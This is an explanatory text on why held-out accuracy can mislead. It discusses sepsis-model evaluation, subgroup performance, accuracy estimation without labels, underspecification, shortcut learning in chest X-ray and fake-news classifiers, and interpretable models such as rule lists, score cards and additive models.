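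That last figure assumes pure label shift, but in the table Michigan and Oregon had lower AUROCs as well as more sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they reach the emergency department than infections that develop during a long, complicated stay. Their Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral hospitals, which have more of the second kind.

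Even the good figures may overstate the model's accuracy. Without a blood count, the model can't give reliable scores in the first hour, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having the test. They made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The alerts were also live, so they could have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, which would make the model look more accurate. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels.

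Every site in that study had tuned the model first. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, with the alerts hidden from staff. The AUROC was 0.86, which suggests a hospital can get a respectable AUROC without tuning.

But the figure depends heavily on how the scores are counted. For patients who developed sepsis, the team used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score in the whole stay. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed each hour's score within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Staff deal with alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to their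 experience. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85, when they checked whether sepsis followed each score within 12 hours.

### A weak subgroup behind a good average

Tuttle and colleagues also broke down the AUROC of 0.86 by age.

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Stays with sepsis | 54 | 445 | 550 |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
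| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |

The model was much worse at ranking patients over 69, the group with more than half of the sepsis cases. It issued alerts for almost a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the youngest.

The overall figure stays high because only about 12% of the pairs that the AUROC compares consist of two people over 69. Another 40% pair an older patient who has sepsis with a younger one who doesn't. These pairs are easier to rank because sepsis is ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so a model can do fairly well on them just by giving old people higher scores. A doctor on a geriatric ward has to choose among old people, so 0.75 is the relevant figure there. If a hospital's patients became older on average, the model's overall AUROC could fall even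 if it performed as well as before within each age group.

### When test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

A developer choosing between models would like to know whether the one with the best test score will also be the best somewhere else. Often it will. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on data from a different source. On many datasets the models lay almost exactly on a line:

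Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

Here a and b are constants for each pair of datasets, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On the stretched scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%. For Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%.

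The pattern, known as accuracy on the line, helps identify which model is likely to do better in a new setting. Accuracy can still drop, as it did on the new ImageNet photographs. Estimating the line also requires labelled results from the new setting for at least a few models.

The breast tissue images were a clear exception. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. A buyer who knew only the held-out accuracy could not have told the useless models from the excellent ones.

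Later work has looked for conditions under which the line doesn't hold. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to reverse it, so that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse elsewhere. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and two co-authors, 2025) argues that the standard datasets make the line look more dependable than it is. Most of them contain no shift that would hurt a model that relies on shortcuts, and where there is such a shift, the line disappears. This is a good reason not to treat those datasets as tests of robustness, but it doesn't show how often real deployments involve a shift of that kind.

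Averages can also hide exceptions within a dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the old data and on the new was 0.86. The team then used an algorithm to search for the images on which this correlation was lowest, and found a subset of 55,000, 77% of the total, on which it was −0.60.

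The ranking of two models can reverse on most of the new images and still hold overall if the gap between the models is large enough on the rest. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A on the old data. On 77% of the new images, A gets 70% right and B gets 69%, while on the other 23%, A gets 60% right and B gets 75%. B is still more accurate on the new images overall, at 70.4% to A's 67.7%.

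One objection is that an algorithm designed to find a negative correlation will find one. The team partly addressed this by choosing the images with one set of models and measuring the correlation on different models. Random subsets of the images kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The search's success also varied between datasets. In PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, it found a clear negative correlation on only about 6% of the images.

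It is harder to say what the selected X-rays have in common. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common among them (68%, compared with 61% overall), but this difference is far too small for a hospital to identify the affected patients in advance. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.60 supports only the milder claim that the better models tend to do worse on those images.

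### Estimating accuracy without labels

The direct way to measure accuracy in a new setting is to label some of its cases, but labeling can be slow or expensive. Radar operators, for example, often can't check whether a faint echo was a ship. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to estimate accuracy from a model's outputs alone.

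Average confidence estimates accuracy by averaging the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. If the average over 1,000 new cases is 0.90 and the model is calibrated, about 900 of the answers should be right. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled validation cases to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of cases below it matches the model's error rate. If the model gets 8% of the validation cases wrong and 8% have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 15% of the new cases then fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 15%.

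Both methods assume covariate shift, which means that P(Y | X) must be the same in the new setting. They also assume that the model's confidence is related to its errors in the same way as before. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a set of unlabelled cases is compatible with any labels. If a hospital adopted a new definition of sepsis, the patients' readings and the model's scores would not change, so the estimated accuracy would stay the same even if the true accuracy rose or fell.

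Zang and colleagues also prove that average confidence inherently tends to overestimate accuracy. In effect, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the model's own answers, and no other labels, including the true ones, could be closer. For example, if a detector outputs "no target" with 95% confidence for every echo after a change in the weather, but half of the echoes come from targets, the estimated error is 5% and the true error is 50%.

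The proposed remedy compares the probabilities with the proportions of each label in the earlier labelled data. If half of those labels were targets, the method matches half of the outputs to "target" and half to "no target", and the estimated error is (0.95 + 0.05)/2, or 50%, which is correct. On measured radar data, the method beat the standard ones. But it assumes that the share of targets has not changed, so it would be a poor choice for a sepsis model moved between hospitals with different sepsis rates.

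Another approach is to train two models and count how often they disagree on the new cases. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on the finding that when results on the new cases are plotted against results on the test cases, agreement between models often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so it can be used to estimate that line. But two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, in which case their disagreement understates the error.

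In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of estimating a model's accuracy on 197 shifts in image classification. They improved the methods by adjusting the model's confidence separately for each category it predicts, because models tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones. This change reduced the average gap between estimated and true accuracy from 6.6 points to 5.8, and one version reduced it to 2.9. However, only seven of the shifts came from real differences between medical collections, and the others were artificial distortions of everyday photographs. Even after the adjustment, the estimates were wrong by 21.7 points on average when the new cases came only from the two rarest categories.

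*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting performance under shift and found that these methods fail on datasets where the groups involve a strong spurious correlation. Photographs in which cows almost always stand on grass and camels on sand would have such a correlation. The methods did much better when the researchers divided a collection by category alone, with no such correlation. A model that has learned to recognise grass will probably remain confident when it mistakes a camel in a meadow for a cow, so its confidence gives little warning of the error.

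## When equally accurate models rely on different evidence

Two hypothetical rules detect a disease from a scan. The disease rule uses a sign of the illness itself and is right for 90% of patients in any hospital. The scanner rule uses a mark that one machine leaves in the corner of the image. The hospital that supplied the development data sends most of its sick patients to that machine, so the scanner rule is also right for 90% of patients there. In other hospitals it is right for 50%, which is no better than chance.

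On 10,000 held-out cases from the development hospital, each rule gets about 9,000 right. Testing more cases from the same hospital wouldn't tell the two rules apart, and neither would examining the cases where they disagree. If they make their mistakes independently, they disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and each is right in half of those. But a hundred labelled cases from another hospital would almost certainly tell them apart, because the disease rule would get about 90 right and the scanner rule about 50.

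### Identical training, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases, even with the same data and type of model. They distinguish this from a conflict between the score and the real task, such as when a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may use information that isn't in the photograph, so a model that uses the ink can score higher than one that ignores it. Any procedure that maximises accuracy will then produce a model that uses the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that uses the right evidence would score just as well as the others, but nothing in training or testing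 distinguishes it from the other near-best models. These near-best models are called the Rashomon set, which may also include some simple ones.

A standard model of epidemics shows the problem with only two unknown numbers. Let β be the number of people whom each infected person infects per day at the start, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

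r = β − 1/D

Early case counts give the growth rate r, but many pairs of β and D produce the same r. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both versions match the early counts but later diverge. In this model, the share of the population infected at one time peaks at 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is 30% for D = 10 and 4.5% for D = 2.

The epidemic model is easy to read, but reading it doesn't show which pair is right. A doctor who knows that patients stay infectious for about ten days could reject D = 2, because D stands for something doctors can measure. Epidemiologists who advise governments use outside data in this way to narrow the choice.

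Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so they can fit the same data in far more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of networks on the same data, changing little except the random seed, which determines random choices such as a network's starting values. They then ran stress tests to measure behaviour that testing on ordinary held-out cases doesn't capture.

| Task | Networks | Held-out score | Stress test |
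|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classifying photographs (BiT, a larger network) | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |
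| Rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |

Two of the ResNet-50 networks would typically differ in accuracy by about a tenth of a point on ordinary photographs and by two or three points on pixelated ones. In the pronoun task, the wording of each sentence is enough to show whether "she" refers to the doctor, for example. A model can also guess from how many women work as doctors, and the stress test measures how much it relies on this cue. Some networks relied on it about twice as much as others, but this was almost unrelated to their accuracy, so a model could be accurate without relying on it heavily.

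The same was true of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 versions, then shifted the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, these alterations changed decisions mostly at different points in patients' records. Yet in a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary held-out data.

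Underspecification also affects linear models, which many people regard as readable. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so developers keep only one from each such group, and the choice hardly affects accuracy. All 1,000 models did about equally well on held-out British patients, but their results varied much more on patients from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. A reader could inspect every weight in such a model without learning which variant in a group affects eye pressure.

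These experiments show that models with equal scores can behave differently, but the differences between seeds are often small. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, the ResNet-50 networks averaged 26% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so whatever made them so inaccurate affected all of them about equally. An experiment on skin conditions also provided only weak evidence, because chance could explain most of the differences between models across skin types.

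D'Amour and colleagues argue that their figures understate the problem, because changing the seed yields only a few of the models a procedure could produce. Miller and colleagues' models differed in design as well as seed, and their breast tissue results varied widely, which fits that view.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The scanner mark in the opening example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the task is about. Researchers have found similar shortcuts in real hospital images.

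Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's network of hospitals.

Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A program that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUROC of about 0.86, which is the average of the share of pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai (about 91%) and the share of images without pneumonia that came from the NIH (about 80%). Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking. When they tested their network on each institution separately,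 its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The network didn't receive the name of the hospital, but the image was enough to identify it. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both institutions. A heat map showed that it responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

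This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the researchers drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, each with 5% pneumonia overall. When the rate was 5% at both institutions, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on held-out cases and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. Since the overall rate had not changed, the held-out score most likely rose because the network had learned to recognise the hospital.

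Performance dropped significantly at a new institution in only three of the study's five comparisons, although Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop. The network trained on both institutions had the highest AUROC in Indiana, at 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on only one. This difference could be due to chance, but a model that uses a shortcut can still be the best one available.

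The COVID-19 pandemic produced more extreme cases. Many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt a typical model of this kind using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

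The model's AUROC was 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over guessing. The team also trained a model on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from the same region. Its AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they tested it on the other dataset. Simpler models lost as much accuracy, and so did models tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

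To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted left and right markers and the edges of the image. The team then trained other networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also altered markers and borders.

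Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited images directly. In one example, they swapped the markers on a negative and a positive image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%, and almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The estimate for the positive image stayed at almost 99%, so the model was also using other evidence, which could have been signs of disease or further shortcuts.

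A drop in accuracy at a new hospital can reveal a shortcut, but stable accuracy doesn't rule one out. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets. A model that used position could do well on outside data too, so even the AUROC of 0.76 may partly reflect shortcuts. In the opening example, if the second hospital also sent its sick patients to the marked scanner, both rules would score 90% there.

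Medical practice can create shortcuts that work almost everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It might pass tests at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't been treated yet.

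Two later studies support the main COVID-19 result. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained models to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, and cropped the images to the lungs to remove marks around the edges. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared a model trained on the public COVIDx collection with one trained on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and months.

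| Study | Source of training images | AUROC on the same sources | AUROC on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | Publications and websites (positive), NIH (negative) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Valencia region (both) | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Germany (positive), NIH (negative) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Valencia region (both) | 0.96 | 0.63 |
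| Zhang and colleagues | COVIDx (both) | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Henry Ford Health (both) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

An AUROC of 0.38 means that the model ranked patients in the wrong order more often than the right one, which can happen if a shortcut predicts the opposite outcome in new data. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a developer who looked only at held-out scores would have chosen the COVIDx model, which was much worse everywhere else. This is more serious than underspecification, where the held-out test fails to separate the models, because here the worse model scored higher.

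Zhang and colleagues also found a likely shortcut without examining either model. They altered the contrast or sharpness of half of a set of normal X-rays and trained networks to recognise the altered ones. Although these networks were trained without COVID-19 labels, they separated COVIDx's positive images from its negative ones with an AUROC of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

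In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing a network's design had little effect on performance, but collecting better data had a sizable one.

### Fake news and house style

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) found a similar problem in a popular collection of about 45,000 news articles. The real articles all came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A model can therefore separate them by recognising the publisher, without assessing whether the article is true.

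Published models often report an F1 score above 0.98 on this collection. F1 combines positive predictive value (PPV) with sensitivity, treating "fake" as the positive class:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Verma first looked for leakage and found three sources. A field giving each article's subject perfectly identified the fake articles. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of real articles and almost no fake ones. Exact copies of training articles made up 19.4% of the test articles. Removing all three lowered the F1 of a logistic regression only slightly, from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

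This model gives a weight to each word and two-word phrase, so Verma could list the ones that mattered most. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays counted as evidence that an article was real, while "video" and "getty images" counted as evidence that it was fake. A reader of this list could reasonably suspect that the model was responding to house style, but the weights did not isolate the shortcut. The style affected so many words that F1 was still 0.926 after Verma removed the 1,000 single words with the largest weights and every phrase containing them.

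To check whether the models had learned anything about truth, Verma tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models' AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as a program that always outputs "real". Some of this failure may be due to length, since the statements average 18 words and the articles 415.

A test within the original collection avoids that difficulty. Verma trained models on some subjects, mostly American politics, and tested them on others, such as world news. The measure was average precision, the mean positive predictive value as the threshold falls to include each fake article in turn. For the best linear model, it fell from 0.9995 on held-out articles about familiar subjects to 0.9475 on new subjects. DistilBERT, a neural language model, scored higher on familiar subjects but lost more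 than twice as much, falling from 1.0000 to 0.8711.

Both drops in average precision are partly due to the smaller share of fake articles in the new test, 12% compared with 46% in the ordinary one. Average precision depends on that share, although Verma treats it as unaffected. AUROC doesn't depend on it and fell much less, to 0.987 for the linear model and 0.965 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT still did worse than the linear model on the same new articles, so the change in share doesn't explain their ranking.

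The comparison between DistilBERT and linear models depends on which linear model is used. Verma trained DistilBERT with five seeds, and the best version reached an average precision of 0.923 on new subjects, which beats the logistic regression's 0.902 but not the best linear model. The five versions are also a clear case of underspecification. Their F1 on validation articles was 0.9999 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, but their average precision on new subjects had a standard deviation of almost six points.

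When Verma instead trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, accuracy barely dropped. The newer articles came from the same publishers and had the same house style, so the shortcut still worked on them, as a shortcut can on outside X-rays.

### Identifying the evidence a model uses

Two models that give the same answers on the test cases get the same score, so you can't tell from the score what evidence either of them uses. Researchers can investigate this by separating two kinds of evidence that normally occur together, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers. But they first have to suspect a particular feature. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients perfectly, but they didn't notice that the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours until they looked through the images by hand.

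These studies don't settle whether interpretability can identify the evidence a model relies on. DeGrave and colleagues think explanation methods should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, and their maps pointed to markers that turned out to matter. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used a similar method to check whether further training had made their model rely on the lungs, but the results were inconclusive.

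## What an interpretable model is and how it is checked

DeGrave and colleagues had to edit X-rays to find out what their network relied on, because nobody could tell from the network itself. An interpretable model should make such experiments less necessary, since people can follow how it reaches its predictions. Researchers broadly agree on that aim but define interpretability differently, so some common models count as interpretable under one definition but not another.

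### Definitions of interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by whether people can understand a system, so developers can't tell from the definition what kind of model to build. They say researchers had mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it". A team would declare a type of model, such as a list of rules, interpretable and then look for the most accurate model of that type. This approach doesn't settle whether a list of 200 rules is as interpretable as a list of three.

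Besides experiments with the intended users, Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two cheaper ways to check interpretability. In one, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output for a new case. The other involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules. Counting rules is useful only if experiments have already shown that people find shorter rule lists easier to use.

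*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* looks at the model instead of the reader and describes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take a case and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training method well enough to prove things about it, for example that it always arrives at a single solution.

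Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no single definition of interpretability can suit every field. In that paper, an interpretable model is usually one whose form developers have restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For example, a lender might require that an extra missed payment never improves a credit score. Limiting a model to a few inputs makes sense for a table of patient records, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The same limit would make no sense for photographs because, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a classifier that used only a few pixels would hardly be easier to understand.

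Three examples show where the definitions differ. The first is a linear model that adds up 4,000 weighted entries from a patient's record. The second is a neural network with only 11 parameters, which uses three inputs to compute two intermediate values, called hidden units, and combines those into its output. The third is a short formula that a company keeps secret.

| | Linear model with 4,000 inputs | Neural network with 11 parameters | Short secret formula |
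|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone present it in understandable terms? | Perhaps, one patient at a time | Perhaps, with graphs | Only its owner can |
| Can a person work through a prediction? | Not in a reasonable time | Yes, with a calculator | Only its owner can |
| Does every part have a meaning? | Yes, if every input does | No, the hidden units have no obvious meaning | Outsiders can't tell |
| Do people understand the training method? | Yes | Much less well | Outsiders can't tell |
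| Does its form suit the field? | Partly, because the effects simply add up | Only if someone designed it to | Possibly |

The linear model here is too long for anyone to work through, but a person can calculate the neural network's output in a minute with a calculator. This reverses the usual view that linear models are readable and neural networks are not. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself. Even so, a person could calculate the network's output correctly without understanding the model well enough to explain why raising one input lowers it.

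Simulatability is also hard to judge for decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions. A tree with up to ten yes-or-no questions per case can have 1,024 end points, far too many for a person to take in at once, but a person can follow any single prediction by answering at most ten questions.

The secret formula is a black box even though it is simple, because Rudin uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to understand and for functions their owners keep secret. Some models are both. People at least know which inputs a complicated public model uses and can analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to run a simple secret model on their own cases. A company also has a reason to make a secret model complicated, because outsiders could easily reconstruct a very simple one.

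Rudin's main example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it, much like the first version of Epic's sepsis model. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, though they could see it immediately if the company published the formula.

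COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three entries per form, about 3% would. A defendant who can't see the formula will find it hard to show that a mistake mattered.

### How developers build interpretable models

One way to get a readable model is to make complexity costly during training. Let F be a family of models, such as all rule lists, and let n be the number of training cases. Rudin's objective is to find the model f in F that minimises

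(training cases that f gets wrong) / n + λ × size(f)

For a rule list, the size is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if doing so cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

Suppose a three-rule list gets 340 of 1,000 training cases wrong. With λ set to 0.01 per rule, its total is 0.34 + 0.03, or 0.37. A fourth rule that corrected seven errors would raise the total to 0.333 + 0.04, or 0.373, which is worse. A rule that corrected 15 would lower it to 0.325 + 0.04, or 0.365, so the method would include it. Developers can choose λ by trying several values on held-out cases, or by deciding how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter list.

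There are too many possible lists to try them all. Older methods added conditions one at a time and then removed the unhelpful ones. Rudin says these methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. If such a method produced a poor model, developers couldn't tell whether no good short list existed or the method had failed to find one.

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) avoids this problem by finding a list and proving that no other list has a lower total. It can do this because it uses theorems to rule out huge groups of lists without examining them. For example, once CORELS has found a list with a total of 0.37, it can ignore every list of 37 or more rules, because their penalty alone would be at least 0.37.

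On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to produce this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.

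For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data.

A man of 19 with a clean record matches the first rule. A man of 30 with three previous offences matches none of the rules, so the prediction is no arrest. One objection is that a woman of 22 with two previous offences gets a prediction of arrest, but a woman of 20 with the same record does not, because the first rule covers only men and the second starts at 21. A court might also refuse to use a person's sex at all. People can raise these objections because they can read the list, although reading it doesn't settle them.

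A score card adds up points instead of checking rules in order. Doctors have written hundreds of these by hand. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when one card for predicting parole violations gave points for being a "recent immigrant". RiskSLIM, a program that builds score cards from data, produced this one for predicting arrest within three years of release:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
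| Two or more previous arrests | +1 |
| Previous arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| Previous arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The card's table of risks follows the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 1))

Someone released at 22 with two previous arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a 73.1% risk of arrest. Someone released at 45 with the same record scores 0, which means a 26.9% risk. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

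A developer could try to make such a card by rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression, but the results tend to be inaccurate. Two weights of 0.4 would both round to zero, for instance, and the card would lose both items. RiskSLIM searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10 and minimises

average of −ln(pᵢ) + λ × number of items with points

where pᵢ is the probability that the card gives to what really happened to person i. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score card by hand, and RiskSLIM helped with the task.

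Because points depend on fixed thresholds, a person's predicted risk can drop sharply on their fortieth birthday. A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. If p is the probability of the outcome,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each function f gives the contribution of one input. The contribution of age, for example, does not depend on any other input, so people can examine each function's curve separately. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) also includes some functions of two inputs, drawn as heat maps.

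Their model of death from pneumonia has a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being under 50 contributes about −0.27 and being 86 contributes about +0.35. If everything else contributes zero, the risk is 7.8% for the younger patient and 13.6% for the older one. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which would raise a risk of 10% to at least 23%.

Photographs don't come with meaningful inputs such as age, so developers need a different approach, such as the prototype network. This is an image classifier with an extra layer at the end. During training, the layer selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a typical blue jay. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and outputs the species with the highest total. In one of Rudin's examples,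 the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows, so the network classifies it as one.

These comparisons are part of the model's calculation, not an explanation that another method produces afterwards. But people can follow only the last step, because the layers that measure similarity are those of an ordinary neural network. People can see that the network treats two patches as similar, but not whether it does so because of their shape, colour or background.

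Some recent methods produce many models instead of one. Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, search for all near-best decision trees that deal with the highest-risk cases first. They penalise each question whose two possible answers both lead to further questions, so a tree with no penalty is a rule list. Experts can reject a tree that conflicts with what they know and choose another straight away, instead of waiting for developers to train a new model, as they did with earlier methods.

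### The pneumonia model

Caruana and colleagues revisited a large project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. The project also tested a method that produced readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

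The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk of death.

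The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could repair it by, for example, removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It was less accurate and had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

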